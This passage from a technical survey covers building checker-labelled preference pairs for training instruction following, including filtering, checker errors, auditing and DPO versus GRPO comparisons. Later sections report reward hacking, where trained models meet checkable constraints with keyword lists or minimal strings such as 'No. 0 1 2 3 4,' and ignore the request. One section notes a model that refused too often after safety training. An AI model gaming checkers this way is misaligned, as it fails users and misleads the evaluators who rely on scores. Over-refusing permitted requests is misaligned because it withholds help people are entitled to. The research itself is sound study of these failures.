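Choosing pairs by soft score keeps more than 99% of the four-constraint prompts, even with the weaker model. However, about 90% of that model's responses that satisfy exactly three of the four constraints fail the sentence constraint. When such a response is the best one available, the pair teaches format, keywords or length, and rarely the sentence constraint that made the prompt hard.

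### How pass rates fall as k grows

The example multiplies pass rates, which is only an approximation. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark of coding tasks with added instructions, describes the same multiplicative decline. When given three or more instructions, most of the advanced models it tests follow all of them less than half the time.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary writing by adding between one and ten compatible instructions to each of 216 task descriptions from IFEval, so that only the number of instructions changed. They checked the answers with code. As the number of instructions rose, the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied fell steadily for all ten models, even though accuracy on individual instructions stayed fairly high.

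They also found that a logistic regression on the number of instructions could predict this share to within about 10%, even for combinations not used to fit it. About 500 samples were enough for the fit. A developer could forecast pass rates at each k the same way, using a small pilot before the full run.

As constraints are added, pass rates can fall faster than multiplying the per-constraint pass rates would predict. Before any training, the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that Kim and colleagues used satisfied every constraint in 27.8% of its responses to test prompts with four constraints, 14.2% with five and 7.3% with six. If each constraint had the same independent chance of success, the four-constraint rate would imply 73% per constraint and therefore about 15% with six, twice the actual rate. Extra constraints probably make the others harder to meet, and larger sets are more likely to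 include constraints that are hard to satisfy together.

Variation in difficulty lowers the share of prompts that survive, so applying the survival formula to these averages gives only an upper limit. With eight samples, at most 93% of prompts like these could survive at k = 4, 70% at k = 5 and 46% at k = 6.

### Shifts in real data

Pyatkin and colleagues also found a skew toward prompts with few constraints when they built preference pairs. They wrote prompts with up to five constraints and sampled completions from five models. The share of completions that satisfied every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama3-8B to 26% for Qwen-72B. Of the fully correct instances, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five.

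They don't report how many prompts they generated at each k. If the numbers were equal, a one-constraint prompt was 27 times as likely to produce a fully correct instance as a five-constraint prompt, so each added constraint cut the chance by a little more than half on average. The rate of decline was similar in Kim and colleagues' test prompts.

The 54% and 2% figures describe correct completions, not the final pairs. If all five models pass an easy prompt, it has no rejected response and drops out. One-constraint prompts therefore probably make up a smaller share of the pairs than of the correct completions. The finished set had 31,751 prompts, each with one completion that satisfied every constraint and one that did not.

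Using five models helped less than it might have, because most of them passed the same easy prompts and failed the same hard ones. Suppose each model answers each prompt once. If the models' successes were unrelated, about 58% of prompts would have both a pass and a failure. If instead a weaker model never passed a prompt that a stronger one failed, the 26% of prompts that Qwen-72B passed would include every success by any model. All five models would pass 6% of the prompts, leaving only 20% with mixed results. The real share must lie between 20% and 58%, and it falls as the models agree more.

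A better model can yield fewer mixed prompts. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each IFEval prompt before and after training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. The average pass rate rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts with at least one passing response fell by 9.8 points. After training, some previously mixed prompts had only passing responses, and others had none. The average pass rate also rose while the share of prompts with a passing response fell for a second model and on IFBench, though the effect was smaller on IFBench.

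In a more extreme case, Wei and colleagues trained a model on checkable constraints and then switched to mathematics. Over the next 20 steps, the share of problems with mixed results fell from 33.6% to 1.6%, leaving almost every problem all-pass or none-pass. They ran each setting only once, so the exact numbers may not repeat. Still, a developer comparing sampling models should count the mixed prompts in a pilot instead of choosing the model with the highest accuracy.

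### Checking only the chosen response

Lambert and colleagues used a different filter for Tülu 3. For each prompt with added IFEval constraints, they took the highest-rated of four responses as the chosen one and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one. They then ran the checkers on only the chosen responses and kept the pairs that passed, which reduced the set from more than 66,000 pairs to about 26,000. They call the smaller set IF-augmented-verified.

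This one-sided filter removes none-pass prompts, since a chosen response can't pass if no response does. But it keeps all-pass prompts, where both responses satisfy the constraints and the label reflects only what GPT-4o preferred, such as a more helpful tone. The filter also discards prompts where the chosen response fails but another of the four passes, even though the developer could get a good pair by making the passing response the chosen one.

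Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge ignores the constraints and that all responses to a prompt have the same pass rate. The two filters then compare as follows:

| Pass rate | Kept if only the chosen response is checked | Of those pairs, rejected response also passes | Kept if four samples must be mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 34% |

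Checking only the chosen response favours easy prompts, and pairs from easier prompts carry less information about the constraint. About 39% of the pairs in the Tülu 3 experiment passed this filter. On the assumptions behind the table, at least 39% of the surviving pairs would have a rejected response that also passes. The real share could be lower, because GPT-4o rated instruction following, or higher, because difficulty varied. Running the same checkers on the rejected responses would have measured this share with almost no extra work.

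Adding the verified set to a baseline mix raised the IFEval score by only about one point and slightly lowered the average across all benchmarks. Persona IF, the set built by relaxing constraints, raised IFEval more. Combining the two sets gave the best IFEval score but a slightly lower average, so Lambert and colleagues used the unverified IF-augmented data in their final mix instead.

That one-point gain comes from comparing a mix with the verified pairs to a mix without them, so it doesn't measure the value of filtering. Isolating the filter would have required comparing 26,000 verified pairs with 26,000 unverified ones. The result also provides little evidence about a filter that requires the rejected response to fail as well.

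Weng and colleagues measured how often model judges pick a response that breaks a constraint, using 100 prompts, each with 16 responses that differed in their checker results. When language models alone scored the responses, the top-ranked one satisfied every checkable constraint 48.0% of the time. Adding the checkers' results to the score raised this to 69.5%. Some prompts may have had no response that satisfied every constraint, so not every miss was necessarily a judging error.

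### Whether losing high-k prompts matters

With a weak sampling model, the filter removes many of the prompts with the most constraints. An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that this may do little harm. They trained on prompts with four, five or six constraints and tested each model on IFEval and on their own six-constraint prompts.

Within each comparison, they held four things equal: the number of pairs, the number of distinct prompts, the method of producing responses, and the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response always missed exactly one constraint. The table gives the average hard scores:

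| Method and margin | IFEval: k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 | Six-constraint test: k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, 3 | 79.70 | 79.51 | 77.83 | 14.27 | 14.70 | 12.28 |
| Independent samples, 2 | 79.36 | 78.58 | 76.73 | 14.78 | 13.61 | 12.87 |
| Tree search, 3 | 78.94 | 78.72 | 78.13 | 14.40 | 14.25 | 14.45 |
| Tree search, 2 | 79.12 | 77.53 | 77.18 | 15.66 | 15.20 | 12.84 |

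Training on four constraints scored higher than training on six in all four IFEval comparisons. On the six-constraint test, it scored about two to three points higher in three comparisons and effectively tied in the fourth. With about 500 test prompts, any one of these gaps could be partly due to chance, but their direction is consistent. Training on five constraints usually came close to training on four.

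The result is surprising, since one would expect practice with six constraints to help most on a six-constraint test. One possible reason is that a margin of 3 is a smaller share of the constraints when k is larger. At k = 4, the chosen response satisfies three constraints and the rejected one satisfies none. At k = 6, they satisfy five and two, so the rejected response is already partly right. Kim and colleagues kept the absolute margin equal, and no experiment can also keep the proportional margin equal while k changes. They suggest instead that very difficult prompts overwhelm the model.

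The comparison used data sets of the same size, so it doesn't reflect another disadvantage of high k. Kim and colleagues note that very hard prompts yield few pairs, so producing the same number of pairs at k = 6 takes more prompts or more samples. With a fixed sampling budget, four constraints would probably have a larger advantage.

This doesn't mean that developers should always prefer small k. Kim and colleagues did not test training on prompts with one to three constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues found that allowing up to five or six constraints helped in their GRPO runs, although those runs rewarded partial success and mixed easy prompts with hard ones. The DPO experiment varied only the number of constraints, so it doesn't justify losing a whole constraint type, such as the sentence constraints in the worked example.

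A large change in the data can also have a small effect on the trained model. Chakma and colleagues lost little accuracy when they removed hard problems that supplied about 5% of the usable training signal. They also tried a definition of "hard" that removed about 28% of that signal, and the resulting models still differed by less than one point, too little for the experiment to measure reliably. A shift in the data's make-up is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove damage.

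### Random checker errors

The filter also changes the share of wrong labels. Suppose the hard score is wrong for 2% of responses, at random and equally often in each direction. Because this rate applies to the whole response, each of its k checkers would usually need an error rate below 2%.

If a prompt's constraints are impossible to satisfy, all eight responses break them, but the chance that the checkers wrongly pass at least one is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. In every pair from such a prompt, the chosen response also breaks the constraints, and it may differ from the rejected one only in whatever caused the checker's error.

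Rarely passed prompts are nearly as bad. If a prompt has a true pass rate p, the share of apparent passes that are real is

$$\frac{0.98\,p}{0.98\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)}$$

At p = 0.01, out of 10,000 responses, 98 really pass and get the right verdict, while 198 fail and get a false pass. Only a third of the apparent passes are real. The same thing happens in reverse on very easy prompts:

| True pass rate | Apparent passes that are real | Apparent failures that are real |
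|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 84% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 33% |

Labels are most reliable for prompts with intermediate pass rates, and the filter keeps nearly all of these. It drops most prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1, but the few it keeps disproportionately have checker errors, because an error can make samples that all pass or all fail look mixed.

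In a hypothetical data set of 1,000 impossible prompts and 1,000 prompts with a pass rate of 0.5, the filter keeps about 149 of the impossible prompts and 992 of the others. If each surviving prompt yields one pair, all 149 pairs from the impossible prompts have a wrong label, and so do about 39 of the other 992. Together, these make up 17% of the pairs, even though the checkers are right 98% of the time. Without the impossible prompts, the figure would be 4%.

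With 64 responses, the filter keeps an impossible prompt 73% of the time. With eight responses, requiring at least two passes instead of one lowers the chance of keeping it from 15% to 1%.

### Faults that disappear with the prompts

If a checker makes the same mistake every time, the filter can remove every prompt the mistake affects. For example, if the checker looks for dashes where the prompts ask for plus signs, every correct response fails. No samples pass for any prompt with that constraint, so the filter drops all of those prompts, and the remaining pairs contain no sign of the error.

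If the length checker in the worked example always returned "fail", the filter would remove all 3,000 prompts with a length constraint. With the weaker model, the developer would end up with about 1,170 prompts instead of 3,040, and none would train the model to follow length constraints. The labels on the remaining pairs would all be correct, so someone checking the pairs could detect the fault only by noticing which prompts were missing.

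A checker that always returns "pass" is harder to notice. If its constraint is the only one in the prompt, every response passes and the filter drops the prompt. But other constraints in the prompt can still produce a mix of passes and failures. The prompt then stays in the data with one constraint unchecked, and the chosen response may break it.

Some checker faults still leave both passing and failing samples, so the filter keeps the prompt and wrong labels enter the pairs. If a programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than" in a word-limit checker, it reverses nearly every verdict. If a prompt has only that constraint and a pass rate near one half, its results stay mixed and the filter keeps it with reversed labels.

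Checker crashes can also look like failures. When a generated checker crashed or timed out during scoring, Weng and colleagues' system tried again and, if the problem persisted, counted the constraint as failed. This is cautious for a reward, since no response gets credit without evidence. In a filter for preference pairs, however, a checker that crashes on every response puts all its prompts in the none-pass group. The developer should record crashes separately and leave those prompts undecided until someone repairs the checker.

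### Auditing the filter

An audit requires every checker's result on every response, including responses to dropped prompts. The hard score alone is not enough because it doesn't show which constraint a response broke.

The first step is to make a table of constraint types against values of k. Each cell gives the number of prompts before filtering, the shares that were all-pass, none-pass and mixed, and the pass rate of that type's own checker. In the worked example, the weaker model's row for sentence constraints would show a survival rate of 67% at k = 1 and 42% at k = 4. A steady fall like this is expected from a hard constraint, but a pass rate of exactly zero or one at every k suggests a bug.

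The table's survival rates are less reliable for constraint types with few prompts. Weng and colleagues extracted 8,887 checkable constraints from about 5,000 prompts in an existing training set. Of these, 31% required including certain text, while only 20 specified how a particular paragraph should end. If those 20 constraints came from separate prompts with a true survival rate of 50%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Rare types therefore need extra prompts to give a useful estimate.

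The developer can then recalculate the hard scores while ignoring one checker at a time, which requires no new samples. If leaving out the length checker turns hundreds of none-pass prompts into mixed ones, those prompts had no passing samples because of the length constraint. The model may struggle with length, or the checker may be wrong, and the developer has to read some responses to find out which.

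A hand-read sample should cover all three groups, with a different test for each:

| Group | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None-pass | write a correct answer and run the checkers on it | a checker that rejects good answers, or constraints that conflict |
| All-pass | write an answer that breaks one constraint and run the checkers on it | a checker that accepts anything, or a constraint that any normal answer meets |
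| Mixed | read the chosen and rejected responses against the prompt | false passes, false failures, reversed labels, or empty answers that pass |

The sample should include several prompts for each constraint type. If one broken checker accounts for 1% of the none-pass group, 50 prompts drawn at random will miss it about 60% of the time. Sampling five prompts per type ensures that it is included, and one rejected correct answer is enough to expose a checker that always fails. In the mixed group, prompts with exactly one pass or one failure should be checked more closely because wrong labels are most common there.

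If no samples pass for a prompt but a person can write a passing answer, the prompt should go back into the pool. Otherwise, it needs a new constraint or a corrected checker.

When the developer repeats the filter with a new model, some prompts will change groups by chance. Chakma and colleagues measured this by labelling the same mathematics problems twice with one unchanged model, using 32 samples each time. The two sets of "hard" problems differed about 81% as much as sets from separately trained models did. Running the old model twice therefore shows how much change to expect by chance, and only changes well beyond that are evidence that the new model differs.

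The size of the filtered set also depends on how the developer combines repeated runs. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 candidate problems. Their "hard" set had 74 problems when they excluded those that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, and 228 when they excluded only those that earned no reward in any of the five. An audit should record the exact rule along with the counts so that later audits can be compared with it.

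Once the checkers are sound, the developer can also use the survival table to work out how many new prompts to generate. In the worked example, the filter keeps 42% of the weaker model's four-constraint prompts, so getting 1,200 usable ones requires about 2,830 prompts. The developer can set a target like this for each type and each k, generate the extra prompts, and apply the same filter to them. For cells where almost no prompts survive, editing the constraints is likely to take less compute than generating more prompts of the same kind.

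## What training on the pairs gains and costs

Training on checker-labelled pairs makes a model satisfy more constraints, including types that never appear in the pairs. Reinforcement learning with the same checkers usually raises scores further, but the resulting models often write worse answers. There is much less evidence on whether DPO has the same side effect.

### What the rejected responses add

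Kim and colleagues tested whether pairs work better than the chosen responses alone. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four data sets in two ways: DPO on the pairs, and supervised fine-tuning, which makes the chosen responses more likely and ignores the rejected ones. The data sets had four or five constraints per prompt and came from independent sampling or tree search. The table gives average hard scores, as ranges over the four data sets:

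| Training | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Five-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.71 | 27.77 | 14.15 | 7.34 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 73.30–74.77 | 28.17–29.70 | 13.49–15.10 | 6.68–7.74 |
| DPO on pairs | 78.47–79.97 | 36.68–39.31 | 20.20–22.63 | 13.42–15.89 |

On IFEval, DPO gained about seven to eight points and fine-tuning gained two to three. On the six-constraint test, DPO roughly doubled the score, while fine-tuning hardly changed it. Fine-tuning made three passes over the data and DPO only one, so fine-tuning's smaller gains probably weren't due to too little training. Fine-tuning imitated the chosen responses, which were the model's own samples, so it mostly reinforced what the model already did. DPO also made the failing responses less likely.

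The doubled six-constraint score reflects a smaller relative improvement on each constraint. If all six constraints were equally hard and independent, a score of 7.34% would mean that the model satisfied each one about 65% of the time, and the scores after DPO would mean about 72–74%. This improvement is in line with the IFEval gain. After DPO, the model still fails at least one constraint in about 85% of its six-constraint responses.

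The tests use IFEval's constraint types and the training data don't, so the improvement reflects some transfer, although several training types closely resemble the test types. The gain was much smaller in Tülu 3, where adding verified pairs to a mix of other preference data raised the IFEval score by about one point.

### IFBench and recent scores

IFBench is a harder test of transfer because Pyatkin and colleagues designed its 58 constraint types to differ from IFEval's. They fall into seven categories: counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and a mixed "custom" group. One type requires the response to contain an exact number of numerals, and another requires it to contain two declarative sentences for every question.

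The word category was the hardest for Tülu-3-8B-DPO, which satisfied only 7.0% of its constraints. GRPO with checkers raised that to 48.1%.

IFBench also has a multi-turn version, in which the model answers a request and then rewrites its answer to meet a constraint. This seems easier. After GRPO on single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on the ordinary version and 71.7% on the multi-turn version.

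Leading models scored below 50% on IFBench when it came out in 2025. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested newer frontier models and found that scores varied widely. They also had three language models rate how well each response answered the underlying request, and models with higher IFBench scores tended to get lower ratings. This matters because Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, uses IFBench as its only measure of instruction following.

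Recent models still have trouble with constraints that apply to a whole response. In October 2026, Goldstein and colleagues published results for 17 models on LIFT-Bench, which asks for a document on a given topic. Each constraint applies to one section in its structured tasks and to the whole document in its flat tasks, as in IFBench. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on the structured tasks and 0.71 on the flat ones. The best model on the flat tasks, Kimi K3, averaged 0.84. These are weighted soft scores that include judged content, so they aren't comparable with IFBench percentages. The small GPT-5 nano matched GPT-5.5 on the flat tasks, so scores on those tasks may be a poor measure of a model's general ability.

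IFBench figures from different reports aren't fully comparable either. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model meant to run on personal devices, uses 294 of the 300 prompts and averages four runs. It compares its own measurements for two models with a developer's published score for a third. Leaving out six prompts can move a score by up to two points, which is as large as some of the differences developers report. Yoon and colleagues use loose checking, while Pyatkin and colleagues use strict checking to compare DPO with GRPO.

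### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

For that comparison, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on the 31,751 prompts for which they had a fully correct completion and an incorrect one. They started from two versions of Tülu 3 8B, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one that had also gone through general preference training. The starting scores come from a separate table in the paper:

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
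|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | none | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuned | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Preference-trained | none | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Preference-trained | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Preference-trained | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

On IFEval, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 and 10.0 points, far more than sampling error would explain. DPO didn't improve the IFEval score at all when it started from the preference-trained model. On IFBench, GRPO's lead was only 3.4 and 1.3 points. With 300 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain either gap. The training prompts included IFEval's constraint types, so GRPO was clearly better at teaching constraints the model had practised, but the experiment doesn't show that it was better at teaching new ones.

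The comparison limited GRPO to prompts that had produced a preference pair, although GRPO with a reward for each satisfied constraint can also learn from prompts where no response is perfect. In the main GRPO run, which didn't have this restriction, the preference-trained model reached 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench, which are 2.6 and 14 points higher than in the restricted run. Other settings may have differed too, but the choice of prompts could matter more for unseen constraints than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

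The setup also put DPO at a disadvantage. DPO trained on completions from five other models, while GRPO trained on the model's own samples. Each DPO pair matched a random passing completion with a random failing one, so many pairs may have differed by a single constraint. Kim and colleagues found that such narrow margins work poorly. Pyatkin and colleagues also set β to 5, which is reasonable for length-normalised DPO but would keep a model trained with the plain loss very close to its starting point.

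DPO can do much better with fresh samples. When Yamashita and colleagues sampled new responses at every step, a DPO loss on Pareto pairs roughly matched or beat GRPO on instruction following. Much of the gap in the Tülu experiment may therefore come from using old responses written by other models.

### Better constraint scores, worse answers

The GRPO training that produced the high scores also lowered scores on other tests. In the main run by Pyatkin and colleagues, where checkers were the only source of reward, the score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. This test uses a language model to compare answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Accuracy fell less on school mathematics, from 84.3% to 83.2%, and on a test of general knowledge, from 68.7% to 66.4%.

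They also asked GPT-4.1 to rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts after removing the constraints from the prompts. It rated the responses from before GRPO higher on both benchmarks. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be poor however good the model is. But some responses neglected the request far more than the constraints required. For example, one model wrote repeated keywords instead of solving the flower-shop problem.

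Yoon and colleagues measured this loss in more detail by training five model configurations with GRPO on constraint prompts released with IFBench, using the soft score as the reward. Average IFBench accuracy rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the average rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The rating fell by 2.05 points on prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points on prompts that it passed both times. The 1.26-point drop is stronger evidence of damage, because the responses from before training also met the constraints but answered the request better.

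The loss was largest on word-level constraints, which also had the largest gains in accuracy. Responses also became shorter. For the smallest model without a reasoning step, Qwen3-1.7B, the average length fell from 485 tokens to 152.

Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks that grade responses against detailed criteria, including some that code can't check. Training with checkers improved only 14 of the 45 scores across the five configurations, and six of those came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on. Reasoning before answering may offer some protection, but the smaller model with reasoning improved on only three of its nine scores.

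Large released models show similar behaviour. One IFBench prompt requires exactly five numbers in the response. Without that constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33 out of 10. With it, the model's entire response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passes the checker but was rated 2.00. Yoon and colleagues compared three models from OLMo 3, an open model family, before and after their final reinforcement-learning stage. Afterwards, all three satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well. That stage also included other tasks, so the constraint training may not be the only cause.

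None of these results shows how DPO on constraint pairs affects answer quality. Kim and colleagues report only how well their models follow constraints, and Pyatkin and colleagues do the same for their DPO runs. The OLMo models had better ratings after DPO than after reinforcement learning, but that comparison doesn't show how the DPO stage itself changed the ratings.

The loss is probably smaller with fixed pairs, because they don't reward new loopholes and the developer can read them beforehand. But pairs can have other side effects, such as the much longer responses in the bidirectional preference study by Wang, Lu and colleagues. The developer should rate the model's answers to the same requests, without the constraints, before and after DPO, as these studies do for GRPO.

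### Rewarding the answer as well

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by adding a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a response. Let $V$ be a response's reward from the checkers and $S$ its score from the reward model. A response with no reward from the checkers gets no adjustment. For all others, the final reward is

$$F = V + b, \qquad b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{when } S > \alpha \\ -\tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

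They set the threshold $\alpha$ to 7, close to the reward model's average score. A good answer scores 1.5 points more than a poor one with the same checker result. Suppose a prompt has four constraints, each worth one point. A keyword list that satisfies all four scores 3.5, while a good answer that satisfies three scores 4. A good answer that satisfies only two scores 3, which is less than the keyword list.

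| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO, checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO, checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than half of the IFEval gain and about a quarter of the IFBench gain. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the constraint scores as slightly lower, which understates the 14.6-point difference on IFBench. The run with the reward model lasted 1,100 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

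Goldstein and colleagues argue that a general reward model doesn't separate doing the task from following the constraints. Their training set, LIFT-Train, includes the required content in its checklist. A language model judges whether each section covers what the prompt asks for, and code checks the rest. A document that meets every formatting rule but has no substantive content gets almost no credit. Training on LIFT-Train didn't lower scores on AdvancedIF, a harder benchmark with criteria written by experts, whereas training on IFTrain did. But the labels again depend on a judge, which had an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

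Yoon and colleagues use the frozen reference model instead of a judge. Their method, CALIF, shows it only the request, without the constraints, and measures how likely it finds each response. A real description of a folding bicycle is a fairly likely reply to "Describe a folding bicycle for a shop website", while a list of keywords is not. With $\ell$ as the average log-probability per token and $S(y)$ as the soft score, the reward is

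$$r(y) = \begin{cases} S(y) & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ S(y) + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[S(y) > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bracket equals 1 when the response satisfies at least one constraint and 0 otherwise. The limits come from two answers that the reference model writes before training. The lower limit $\ell_0$ is the score of its answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit $\ell_1$ is the score of its answer to the request alone. The upper limit is needed because repetitive text is also highly predictable, as the results for Qwen3-1.7B show:

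| Reward | IFBench | Answer rating | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checkers plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

A bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect on training, even though it is smaller than the 0.2 added by satisfying one more constraint out of five. When all the samples for a prompt satisfy the same number of constraints, the bonus is often the only difference between their rewards. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which scales the bonus up to a full-sized training signal. This may be why the bonus works so well.

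Across the five configurations, CALIF kept the average rating at 4.59 and raised IFBench accuracy to 34.64%, a gain less than half as large as the one from checkers alone. It also improved 40 of the 45 scores on the other three benchmarks. Strengthening GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the reference model was less effective. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty large enough to preserve the answer rating left IFBench accuracy at 23.00%, close to its starting value.

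For fixed pairs, the simplest equivalent is to test quality when choosing the responses. If several responses pass every checker, the developer can choose the one with the highest reward-model score and drop the prompt if that score is low. This only requires scoring the existing responses once. These studies didn't test this method with DPO, but it would at least remove responses that pass the checkers but ignore the request.

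### What checker training does to other skills

Models usually go through several training stages, and a change that looks harmless after one stage can make the next less effective. Wei and colleagues studied this by training Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics and instruction following. The mathematics reward depended only on the final answer, while the instruction-following task used IFTrain and required responses to satisfy every constraint. They trained on each task alone and then continued with the other. They sampled up to 32 responses per test prompt to see what each model could still produce.

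Training on constraints made the model worse at mathematics. The share of AIME competition problems that it solved in at least one of k attempts fell at every tested k from 4 to 32. Its responses also changed from step-by-step solutions to immediate answers.

Most of the change was at the start of the response. Wei and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the original and trained models. On AIME problems, the difference at the first token was 10 to 107 times the average difference later in the response. After constraint training, the most likely first word was "Answer", whereas after mathematics training it was a word such as "Alright" or "To", which usually led into a worked solution.

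They then tested whether the opening itself mattered. Forcing the constraint-trained models to use a step-by-step opening raised the share of problems they solved at least once in 32 attempts. This worked for both model families, so constraint training had not erased the models' ability to solve the problems. Forcing the original models to begin with a direct answer hurt Qwen3-8B-Base but had a neutral or positive effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

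Attempts to prevent the change had limited success. One attempt fine-tuned the model on 50 correct step-by-step solutions before constraint training. In the best case, only 3% of responses began with a direct answer at step 70, but all did by step 100. For a model already trained on mathematics, a stronger penalty for moving away from that version preserved most of its accuracy but gave the smallest gains in instruction following.

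Separate runs with Qwen3-8B-Base used MathIF to test both skills in the same response:

| Training | Correct answer | Constraints satisfied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

Constraint training left the share of correct answers about the same in these runs, so the harm to mathematical performance seems to depend on the run and the test. In each row, the last figure is close to the product of the other two, so correct answers and satisfied constraints coincide about as often as they would if they were independent. Each kind of training improved the skill it targeted but didn't make the model much better at using both skills together.

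Wei and colleagues ran each setting once and started from models without ordinary chat training, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their main experiments also don't include DPO, but training on pairs could still cause a similar shift if the chosen responses start with the answer more often than the rejected ones. A developer can compare the openings of the two sets before training, then sample some mathematics problems from the trained model. If the samples for nearly every problem are all correct or all incorrect, the model will have little to learn from in a later GRPO stage.

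### When fixed pairs still make sense

Training on fixed pairs is easier and usually less expensive than training on responses sampled during the run. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Pyatkin and colleagues needed about a day on eight GPUs for 2,000 GRPO steps, with 16 new responses per prompt. With fixed pairs, the developer samples and checks the responses once, then reuses them to compare margins, filters or values of β. The training program doesn't have to generate text or run checkers. This advantage shrinks if the developer repeats the sampling after each round of training.

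Training on pairs can also come before reinforcement learning. GRPO starting from the preference-trained Tülu model finished 3.9 points higher on IFEval and 2.0 points higher on IFBench than GRPO starting from the fine-tuned one. The preference training covered many skills, so this result is better evidence for a general DPO stage before GRPO than for constraint pairs in particular.

In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. They built and annotated the constraint pairs by hand, even though code could check some of the constraints. They single out length control as a success.

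The instruction-following score rose only from 2.143 to 2.178 out of 3. The test had just over 300 prompts across five categories, so chance could easily explain the difference. No experiment tested the constraint pairs separately from the rest of the training data. Most of the comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, so the recipe may be older than the report.

For their safety data, Li and colleagues first used refusals written by people as the chosen responses. The model assigned these refusals a low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Instructing the model to refuse and using its own refusals instead avoided both problems. This is another reason to take the chosen responses for constraint pairs from the model being trained.

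The K2 Team relies on reinforcement learning for instruction following. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team trained five copies of its largest model, one of them on instruction following and on knowing when not to answer, and then merged their weights. It used preference pairs for a narrower problem in the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models, which tended to get stuck in repetitive loops after long training. The team built pairs from examples of these loops in the models' own outputs and added a brief preference stage at the end. A developer could do the same for a type of constraint that a model keeps breaking. If the model still adds a third key to its JSON after reinforcement learning, a small set of pairs from its own responses can target that mistake without another full run.
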